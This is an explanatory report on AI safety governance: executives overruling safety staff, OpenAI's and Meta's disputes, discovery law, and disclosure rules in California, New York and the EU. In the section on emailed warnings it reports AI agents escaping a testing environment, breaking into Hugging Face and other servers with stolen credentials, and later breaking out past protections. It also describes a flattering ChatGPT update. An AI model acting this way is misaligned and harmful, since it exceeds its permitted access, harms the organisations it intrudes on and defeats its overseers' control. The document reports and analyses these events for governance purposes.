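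OpenAI's directors have previously had trouble learning about safety decisions. Before the company set up the SAG, it reviewed major releases through a joint safety board with Microsoft, its largest investor. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that he had heard Microsoft did this without the joint board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of the model and that the joint board had reviewed the test only afterwards.

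According to the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist*, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missed review when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, the company's president, had mentioned it at the meeting. Hagey also writes that, around the same time, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

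According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, did not need the joint board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman this. If this account is right, Altman tried to avoid a review, but the model may still have been reviewed before its release.

The directors fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. A law firm hired by OpenAI later concluded that they had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. OpenAI's new board cited this conclusion when Toner publicly criticized Altman. The conclusion is compatible with her account, because a director can lose trust in an executive who inaccurately describes a safety review even if she thinks the product is safe.

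A written record helped in one of these cases. Toner discovered the difference between Altman's statement and the joint board's approvals because she asked and could compare the two. In the Indian case, the directors did not know to ask. The 2023 framework, which OpenAI adopted a month after Altman's return, would have addressed this problem by sending documents to the directors automatically.

### The emailed warnings

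The warnings of 2026 became public through the press. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during the tests it used to measure their abilities and secure them. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company took no additional security measures, according to a fuller Chinese account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026).

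In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and obtain information they needed for a task (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). 凤凰网 reported that by late September, OpenAI's systems had broken into organizations, or tried to, in about a dozen incidents, some of which involved the websites of US government agencies. Nobody had instructed the models to attempt these break-ins.

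The Times published its story on September 29. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company was committed to security, took every report or concern seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He said it was improving its practices as models became more capable but recognized that it needed to move faster. He added that it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. In the published accounts, he does not deny that the employees sent the emails or that executives answered as the Times described.

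The executives' reply may not have been an override. The two employees spoke anonymously, and the accounts do not give their jobs. If their job was to judge risks, and they advised the company to improve its monitoring before continuing to test, the decision to continue was an override. If they worked on something else or only expressed a general worry, the executives ignored a warning but did not overrule a safety recommendation. The reply suggests that the executives understood the warning as a reason to slow down.

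The emails recorded the warning, the decision, the reason for it and, presumably, the names of those involved, which is most of what an override record should contain. Yet having this record did not change the executives' decision. They may not have expected anyone else to read the exchange, or they may have considered a serious incident unlikely. Either explanation would fit the worked example, in which a private record fails to stop a release that carries a small risk. When the emails eventually reached a wider audience, their only use was to show who had known about the danger.

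The case for blaming the executives is weaker than it looks in hindsight. Employees at a large AI company raise many concerns, and after a disaster, reporters look for the ones that came before it. The public does not know how many other warnings the executives received or acted on, or whether the monitoring these employees wanted would have caught the agents in time. But the failure closely matched the warning, since both involved poorly monitored tests.

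The employees also told the Times that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had ignored them or responded too slowly. They said that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved. When researchers at Hacktron, a security company, showed in July how they could break into OpenAI's systems, Stuckey disparaged the lengths they had gone to. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) traces complaints about security to before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, citing five people familiar with the matter. Most of these accounts come from anonymous or critical sources, but together they describe several years of slow or dismissive responses to security concerns.

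### Whether the advisory group or the committee knew

Neither the Times' account nor OpenAI's reply establishes whether the SAG or the SSC saw the warnings. The rules would have allowed the warnings to reach neither group.

The SAG mainly reviews test results and safeguards before a deployment, but the two employees were worried about the tests themselves, which come earlier. The framework requires strong security for a model with High abilities while it is in development, including continuous monitoring of security logs. If these models had reached that level, poor monitoring might have violated the framework as well as being a bad decision. But the SAG would probably learn of the problem only if someone put it in a report or brought it to the group directly.

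Employees can also report concerns under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. This channel is broader than Anthropic's because it covers concerns about how the company carries out its framework as well as possible breaches. OpenAI promises to track and investigate potential noncompliance. Pusateri's mention of internal channels suggests one possible defense, that the employees should have filed a report instead of emailing executives. However, the executives could have passed the emails on. OpenAI's framework does not promise that the SSC will hear about reports from staff, whereas Anthropic must update its board on them every quarter.

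The SSC could at any time have required a report on the security of testing, and its authority over model development probably let it order better monitoring, but it would have needed a reason to ask. The monthly reports of 2023 might have given it one if the team that wrote them had known about the emails and thought them important enough to include. That is doubtful, because those reports dealt more with the dangers of the models than with the security of the company's own test environments.

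A rule that covered only rejections of the SAG's formal advice would have missed this case, because the disagreement may never have reached the SAG. OpenAI would have had to require executives to forward any written safety objection they declined to act on. That requirement would have created more paperwork and some trivial entries, but it would have given the directors a chance to intervene before July.

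### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI was already reorganizing its safety staff that July. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader. The arrangement may bring safety staff into projects earlier, but it also means the manager responsible for research progress supervises the people who may advise slowing it down.

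The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, weeks after the models' escape. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and then added the company's denial on August 18. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

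Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle these subjects separately, but they disagree largely about whether this still amounts to a team. Constantin argued that no single team could see the whole picture any longer. Jain oversees all three areas, which partly answers this. The change may also have been smaller than the headlines suggested, because a spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams already shared the preparedness work and that the SAG was in charge of all governance. But the SAG depends on others to test the models and write the reports, so someone else has to notice a danger that falls between two subjects before the group can give advice on it.

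On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Leadership can deploy a model rated High once it considers the safeguards sufficient, but OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In May, it said it had treated models as having crossed a threshold, as a precaution, when it could not rule this out.

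In September, OpenAI disclosed that new protections had failed to stop its latest model from breaking out and reaching the internet. A review then found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. The company paused training of its most advanced models and began a full review of their behavior. On September 28, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns, 凤凰网 reported. Executives seem to have followed the kind of advice they had rejected earlier in the year. Public pressure after the attack probably made that easier. The announcement came the day before the Times published the emails, so the story cannot have caused it, although OpenAI may have known the story was coming.

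Altman also promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as Anthropic later did for METR. None of these changes explicitly required executives to record warnings they rejected or send them to the SSC.

### The letter from three dismissed employees

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Neither the Times story nor the three employees' account identifies them as the people who sent the warnings.

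A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the SAG and another body, the Mission Advisory Council. It makes three recommendations. The first is that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company and not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. The second is that it preserve its ability to monitor the reasoning its models write out before they act, which researchers read for signs of bad behavior, and stop developments that would further reduce that ability. The third is that it publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns, and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

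They argue that safety staff see risks first and need to be able to discuss them without fear. They do not ask for their jobs back or describe a particular recommendation that executives rejected, and they do not ask the company to record overrides or notify the SSC of them. Their argument still bears directly on override records, because a record can include only the advice that someone was willing to give.

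OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", Chan reported. The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations, but it did not publish the details.

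The employees say the company gave them more specific reasons. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. In the letter, the three say that she had been given this access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three deny leaking information about Astra to The Information, a news site.

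Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the published evidence. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, and an employee can care about safety and still mishandle them. Privacy or legal advice may also limit what the company can disclose about former staff. But if OpenAI gave Korbak its reason only orally, the SSC may have no document it could use to check whether the company punished him for cooperating with an evaluator it had invited.

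The dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI's account is correct. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Legal protections for employees who report dangers may reassure some staff, but an employee who can't tell which conversations are allowed has a reason to keep a warning vague or out of email. According to the letter, Balesni had been discussing his work on monitoring with board members and senior executives. Conversations like these can alert directors to disagreements that no rule requires executives to report, and they are likely to become rarer if staff consider them risky.

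## Two overrides that became public afterwards: a flattering ChatGPT and Meta's chatbots for minors

The press revealed the emailed warnings at OpenAI, but two earlier disputes became public in other ways. In April 2025, OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT despite some testers' doubts, and published its own explanation a week later. In early 2024, Meta released companion chatbots that teenagers could use, despite objections from its safety staff. Those objections became public two years later, after New Mexico obtained them in a lawsuit. That lawsuit helps explain why a company's lawyers might advise executives never to write an override record.

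### Testers' doubts about a ChatGPT update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that such behavior can raise safety concerns, including about users' mental health.

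OpenAI trains these updates by scoring a model's answers and adjusting the model to give more high-scoring ones. This time it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and the company believes that the new score and several other changes together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

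Before the launch, automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Experienced staff also chatted with the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

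The company then had to decide whether these impressions alone justified withholding the update. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

The users' response was weaker evidence than it looked because the trial used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped to train the model. A model trained to please people will tend to score well on measures of whether they are pleased. The testers were judging something else, so their doubts deserved more weight than the favorable numbers made it seem.

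OpenAI does not report that any tester recommended a delay, so "override" does not fit this launch exactly. But the company considered withholding the update because of the testers' comments, so whoever made the decision understood them as a reason to wait. An override record would have had to explain what the testers objected to. Nobody seems to have worked that out before the launch, and trying to write it down might have led someone to ask the testers.

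### The withdrawal and the promise

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published a short explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Willison (2025) had called it "relatively thin" on his blog, but he was delighted with the longer account of May 2 and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. The longer account is unusually candid about why the company went ahead. However, it does not name the testers or the person who decided, reproduce what the testers wrote, or give the number of people who had doubts.

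OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block the launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "qualitative signals", such as testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try updates early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

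This strengthens testers' position, because someone now has to approve the behavior that worries them. But the same executives can still decide that a tester's doubts are not serious enough, and the company did not promise to write down why.

Outsiders can hardly tell whether the promise has worked. If OpenAI cancels an update because testers dislike it, the public may never learn that the update existed. A smooth release proves little, since the testers may not have objected to it. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is also weak evidence, since it came after the attack on Hugging Face. It would help to know how many launches testers have objected to since May 2025 and how many of those went ahead, but OpenAI did not promise to publish those numbers.

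### What Meta's safety staff wanted for minors

Meta released its AI companions, chatbots that people can talk to as friends or romantic partners, in early 2024. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters story published by DZRH News, describes internal emails and messages about the companions. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had obtained the documents for his lawsuit against Meta, and they became public on January 26, 2026.

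In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to create underage romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block these characters because they sexualized minors. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that, and predicted a backlash.

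The documents include nothing written by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Employees described his views in their messages, and a summary of a meeting on February 20, 2024, recorded some of them.

| Issue | What staff wanted | What Zuckerberg reportedly decided |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' romantic chats with characters under 18 | Block them | Block them |
| Sexual and romantic companions in general | Some safety staff objected to building them | Block "explicit" chats for at least younger teens |
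| Parental controls | Let parents turn the chatbots off | No parental controls |
| Overall strictness | A stricter proposal | "Less restrictive than proposed", with racier chats for adults |

Zuckerberg therefore seems to have accepted Sinha's most specific recommendation. The clearest override concerns parental controls, but even that evidence is thirdhand. In March 2024, an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for the controls but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, "stating Mark decision". Zuckerberg may well have made that decision, but the managers could also have used his name to end the argument. DZRH News does not say what jobs the two employees held, so it is also unclear whether the advice came from people whose job was to judge risk.

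The meeting summary also leaves unclear whether the staff's proposal covered minors, adults or both. Zuckerberg wanted Meta to emphasize choice and "non-censorship", but the only example Reuters quotes is about what adults could discuss. The March messages give more reason for concern about teenagers because, according to them, staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be allowed to use.

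Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". He argued that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create underage chatbots for romance. The messages support him on both points. He did not address parental controls in the remarks Reuters quoted.

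Much about the chatbots was already public when the messages came out. The Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that they engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's guidelines had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta called that passage an error and changed its policies. In January 2026, the week before Reuters described the messages, Meta announced that it had removed teenagers' access to the companions until it could build a new version. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that in Meta's own tests, cited by the state's expert witness Damon McCoy, the chatbots violated content policies up to 67 percent of the time.

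### Where the New Mexico case stands

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, before the company released the companions, and most of the case concerned Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). The jury's penalty was $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total.

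Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, this time without a jury. On August 6 he ruled that Facebook and Instagram had contributed to a public nuisance, which New Mexico courts define as unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, into a fund to reduce the harm.

The judge also ordered Meta to prevent minors in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from simulating such interactions with a minor. He noted that Meta expressed "exasperated surprise" that teenagers misused its chatbots, even though it had given the court plenty of evidence of teenagers evading its safety tools. Clegg's email suggests that at least one senior executive would not have been surprised by the misuse.

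Meta said it would appeal. Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years" and planned to ask the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime, according to Source NM. Meta's obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that the changes would apply only in New Mexico and that Meta had no deadline to introduce them. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) describes a much larger penalty from October, which came from a different case about Facebook users' privacy.

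### A company's own account and documents from a lawsuit

OpenAI explained its decision soon after it withdrew the model, and it gave its reason for going ahead. The Meta documents largely lack such an explanation. But OpenAI wrote the account itself, and readers cannot compare its summary of the testers' doubts with what the testers told their managers. If a tester had explicitly asked for a delay, OpenAI could have described the request as a feeling that something was off.

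The Meta documents contain employees' exact words and several of their names. A lawyer suing Meta chose which ones to publish, and he had good reason to leave out messages that made Zuckerberg look careful. Stone's complaint about cherry-picking is therefore plausible, although Meta could address it by publishing more of the messages itself.

A lawsuit is also a slow and unreliable way to learn about an override. Meta moved the case to federal court for a time and, after the case returned to state court, tried unsuccessfully to have it dismissed. Few parents could have paid for such litigation. The state was already suing over Facebook and Instagram, which put it in a good position to ask about the chatbots.

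Voluntary accounts have a different gap, because a company has much less reason to publish one when nobody outside has noticed the override or when the company still defends it. OpenAI had little to lose by admitting a mistake, since it had already reversed its decision and millions of users had been able to see the problem.

Disclosure of the internal objections did not cause the main reversal in either case. OpenAI withdrew its update after watching how people used it and reading their feedback. Meta changed its guidelines after journalists reported them, and removed teenagers' access before the staff messages came out. The messages may have helped New Mexico in court, but the judge cited expert testimony when he found that people used the chatbots in sexualized ways. Most of the money relates to Facebook and Instagram.

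### Why a lawyer might advise against a record

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to the dispute. This process, called discovery, covers emails, chat messages and meeting notes, even if the writers never expected an outsider to read them. Lawyers can also question employees under oath. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant documents, and a court can punish it for destroying them. A judge may let the company keep trade secrets from the public, but the opposing lawyers will usually still see them.

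Such documents matter because many legal claims depend on what a defendant knew. One of New Mexico's two nuisance claims required the state to prove that Meta had acted "knowingly". The judge relied partly on Meta's own research. A 2018 report described features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like". Tests in June 2019 found that 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" (adults who seek out children to exploit) were teenagers. A 2020 presentation explained why teenagers' developing brains made them vulnerable.

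Meta's employees did this research to understand its users, and the state used it to show that the company had known about the harm. After this, a lawyer could reasonably tell other companies to study less and write less down. An override record is even more dangerous in court than a research report because it shows that a particular executive received a warning and went ahead. A jury could treat that as recklessness, and in many states it could then award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim.

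OpenAI took some legal risk when it said its launch was the wrong call. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair, such as the return to the older model, to prove negligence, because allowing it would discourage repairs. But plaintiffs can usually use a company's own statements against it.

### What attorney-client privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. When the client is a company, the privilege can cover its employees' conversations with its lawyers. It does not cover the underlying facts. For example, an employee who told a lawyer that a filter had failed can keep that conversation private, but must still answer truthfully if the other side asks whether the filter failed.

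In the hypothetical case of the cyberattack filters, the safety team's memo of May 18 is ordinary advice about risk, so the company would have to hand it over. The chief executive's page of reasons is a business document, and sending a copy to a lawyer would not change that. If she wrote to the company's lawyer to ask whether the company could be liable for an attack, that letter would normally be privileged. Courts have more trouble with documents that mix legal and business advice, and often ask which was the main purpose.

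A company might therefore ask its lawyers to write the override record as part of their legal advice. It could probably share the record with its directors without losing the privilege, so the record could still alert the board. But most US courts would treat the privilege as waived if the company gave the record to a regulator, and publishing it would certainly waive the privilege. An executive who wants to keep the record privileged thus has a reason not to share it with anyone outside the company.

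Privilege also does not protect staff warnings in ordinary emails. If the chief executive makes her decision by phone on a lawyer's advice, the opposing side can still obtain the memo that warned her and question her about the call. The company would then have no written answer to the warning, which is roughly Meta's position. If Zuckerberg had a good reason to reject parental controls, it does not appear in the messages that became public.

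### Arguments for writing it down anyway

Writing less down would not have fully protected Meta, because New Mexico also brought a common-law nuisance claim, which did not require proof of knowledge. The judge ruled against Meta on both claims. He held that the company should have expected users to misuse the chatbots, regardless of what anyone had written. Meta's main defense was that it had warned people openly. Its lawyer told the jury that the company "did not deceive anyone", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). Such a defense is stronger when a company's public statements match its internal records.

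A record protects its author mainly against the company's own shareholders. Courts in Delaware, where both Meta and OpenAI are incorporated, rarely second-guess directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith, and a record helps show that they did. A user who was harmed could still cite the rejected warning.

These arguments may not persuade a cautious lawyer. Vague, secondhand notes like those about Zuckerberg are often safer for an executive than a signed refusal, because she can dispute what they mean. As long as executives don't have to put their refusals in writing, good legal advice can leave the public worse off.

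A duty to record would take that choice away. If every developer had to record every override, a lawyer who advised an executive to skip a record would be advising her to break the rule. A record would also look less like an admission of wrongdoing, since careful companies would have to write them too. A missing record would itself be a violation, which an auditor could find without proving that anyone was harmed.

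Regular checks make a smaller penalty for a missing record effective, as the earlier worked example shows. There, a signed record adds 200 to the chief executive's loss if serious harm occurs, which has a probability of 0.02, so avoiding the record reduces her expected loss by 0.02 × 200 = 4. If an auditor checked a quarter of all launches and always noticed a missing record, a penalty above 16 would be enough to make her write it, because 0.25 × 16 = 4. If anyone checked only after a disaster, the penalty would have to exceed 200.

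The duty would have to come from somewhere that executives do not control. A company can adopt the duty as its own policy, but it can also repeal that policy when the records become embarrassing. A statute is harder to escape, though it may require companies to report only some kinds of decisions.

Lawyers could respond to a duty to record overrides by trying to influence the safety advice. If only a formal recommendation triggers a record, a company can ask its safety team for "considerations" or discuss the issue aloud before anyone recommends anything. Such a rule would not have covered the concerns of OpenAI's testers, who felt that something was off but apparently made no formal recommendation. A rule covering any written safety objection would have included the emailed warnings and is harder to evade. It could also require an executive to answer each objection.

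Legislatures could also limit how people use the records. American law does not allow plaintiffs in damages suits to use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, and a 2005 federal law protects certain information that hospitals share to improve patient safety. Similar protection for override records would make people more willing to write frankly, but it would also deprive injured people of evidence and weaken deterrence. A legislature could compromise by shielding the safety team's advice but not the executive's decision. Advisers could then write freely, but plaintiffs would struggle to show how serious a warning the executive had rejected.

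## What California, New York and the European Union require developers to disclose

California, New York and the European Union have all adopted disclosure rules for developers of the most capable models, but none explicitly requires a company to tell an outsider that its executives overruled its safety staff. The EU's rules come closest, because a developer that follows the EU's code of practice must explain to a regulator how it decided to go ahead with a model. California makes companies follow the frameworks they publish and protects some employees who report dangers. New York's law largely copies California's but lets a new state office add reporting duties.

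### What California makes companies publish

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier safety framework covering ten subjects, according to the law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The subjects include "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" and the company's "internal governance practices".

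A company could cover both subjects in a short paragraph stating that specialists assess the risk and the chief executive decides. It would not have to explain what happens when they disagree. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

The duty to comply has more force. If a framework forbids releasing a model until its filters work, an executive who releases it anyway breaks the law as well as company policy. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. If the framework leaves the decision to the executive, her override is legal and she can keep it private. Companies therefore have a reason to write flexible frameworks.

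Developers can also change a framework and publish the new version, with a justification, up to 30 days later. The hypothetical chief executive could relax her company's rule on May 28, release the model on June 1 and publish the change as late as June 27. The attorney general might argue that the old framework still applied on June 1 because it was the version on the company's website.

Her case might fall outside SB 53. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition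 would not seem to cover a criminal who used the model's advice but directed the cyberattack himself. It also would not seem to cover the flattering version of ChatGPT or Meta's companions for teenagers.

A company must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. In the report, a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It does not have to report what its safety staff recommended or who made the decision. Readers might still suspect an override if the summary described weak safeguards and the company released the model anyway.

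SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company would be taking a serious legal risk if it wrote that its safety team had judged the safeguards sufficient when the team had advised waiting. But it could truthfully write that leadership had considered the team's assessment, even if leadership had rejected it.

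### What California's government receives

The transparency report covers only models that a company makes available to others. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. If an executive overruled advice against giving a model to the company's own engineers, the office would learn of it only if someone had included the dispute in the assessment and the summary.

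Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. They must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. They do not have to disclose whether anyone had warned the company.

Most of the qualifying incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if its models' behavior fit this exception. It is debatable whether their behavior did.

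### Protection for employees who report

An employee may be the only person who both knows about an override and has a reason to disclose it. SB 53 protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", who probably include the people whose advice executives might reject. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another protected employee who can investigate the problem. The protection applies only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through catastrophic risk or that the company has violated the law's disclosure rules.

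Journalists and outside evaluators are not on this list. This part of SB 53 would probably not protect Korbak, the OpenAI researcher who said the company dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, for his conversations with METR alone. California's general whistleblower law applies to all employees, but it too mainly covers reports to the government and within the company.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for employees to report dangers. The person who files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This quarterly disclosure is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring that a board be told of an override. It resembles Anthropic's voluntary quarterly updates on noncompliance, but an employee can file a report without alleging a breach if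 the danger is serious enough.

Suppose the filters in the hypothetical case were meant to block help with biological weapons, so that the law clearly applied. An engineer who filed a report on May 29 could be sure only that the directors would see it by late August, long after the release. As an officer, the chief executive would see it too, unless the engineer had accused her of wrongdoing. Saying only that she overruled the safety team might not count as an accusation. If only five people knew about the memo, anonymity would give the engineer little protection.

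The law is stronger after a company retaliates. An employee who sues must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. A company with poor records of why it dismissed someone would struggle to meet this standard. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues and must consider the "chilling effect" on other employees.

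### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops this ban and takes most of its definitions and disclosure duties from California.

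A few differences favor the regulator. Companies must describe their frameworks "in detail". They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. A company that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the state's agreement. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

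The article has no section on employees who report dangers. New York's general labor law protects workers who disclose what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But the RAISE Act does not create an anonymous reporting channel or require companies to pass complaints to their directors.

New York could go further than California without passing another law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and Wiley notes that the office's regulations may include "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could try to use this power to require developers to give confidential notice whenever their executives reject a written safety recommendation about catastrophic risk. A company might argue in court that such a rule exceeds what the legislature intended, since the amendments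 were meant to bring New York's law closer to California's.

### Europe's written reasons for proceeding

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks to public health, safety, rights or society. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign any of the code, so it must show that it complies with the act in some other way.

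Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria set out in their own frameworks and adding a safety margin. The promise covers development and internal use as well as release. Companies must consider offensive cyber capabilities as a source of risk, so the code would cover the hypothetical warning about filters. But it does not specify who in the company must make this determination, so the chief executive could find the risk acceptable even after her safety team had told her it was not.

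She would then have to defend that decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must include "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. It must also describe how the decision to proceed was made, including whether and how independent outside evaluators informed it.

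The code has no matching provision about advice from the company's own staff. A company would find it hard to describe the hypothetical decision honestly without mentioning the team's memo, but it might be less candid and state that leadership decided after a thorough internal review. The AI Office would then have to notice how little this explained and ask for more.

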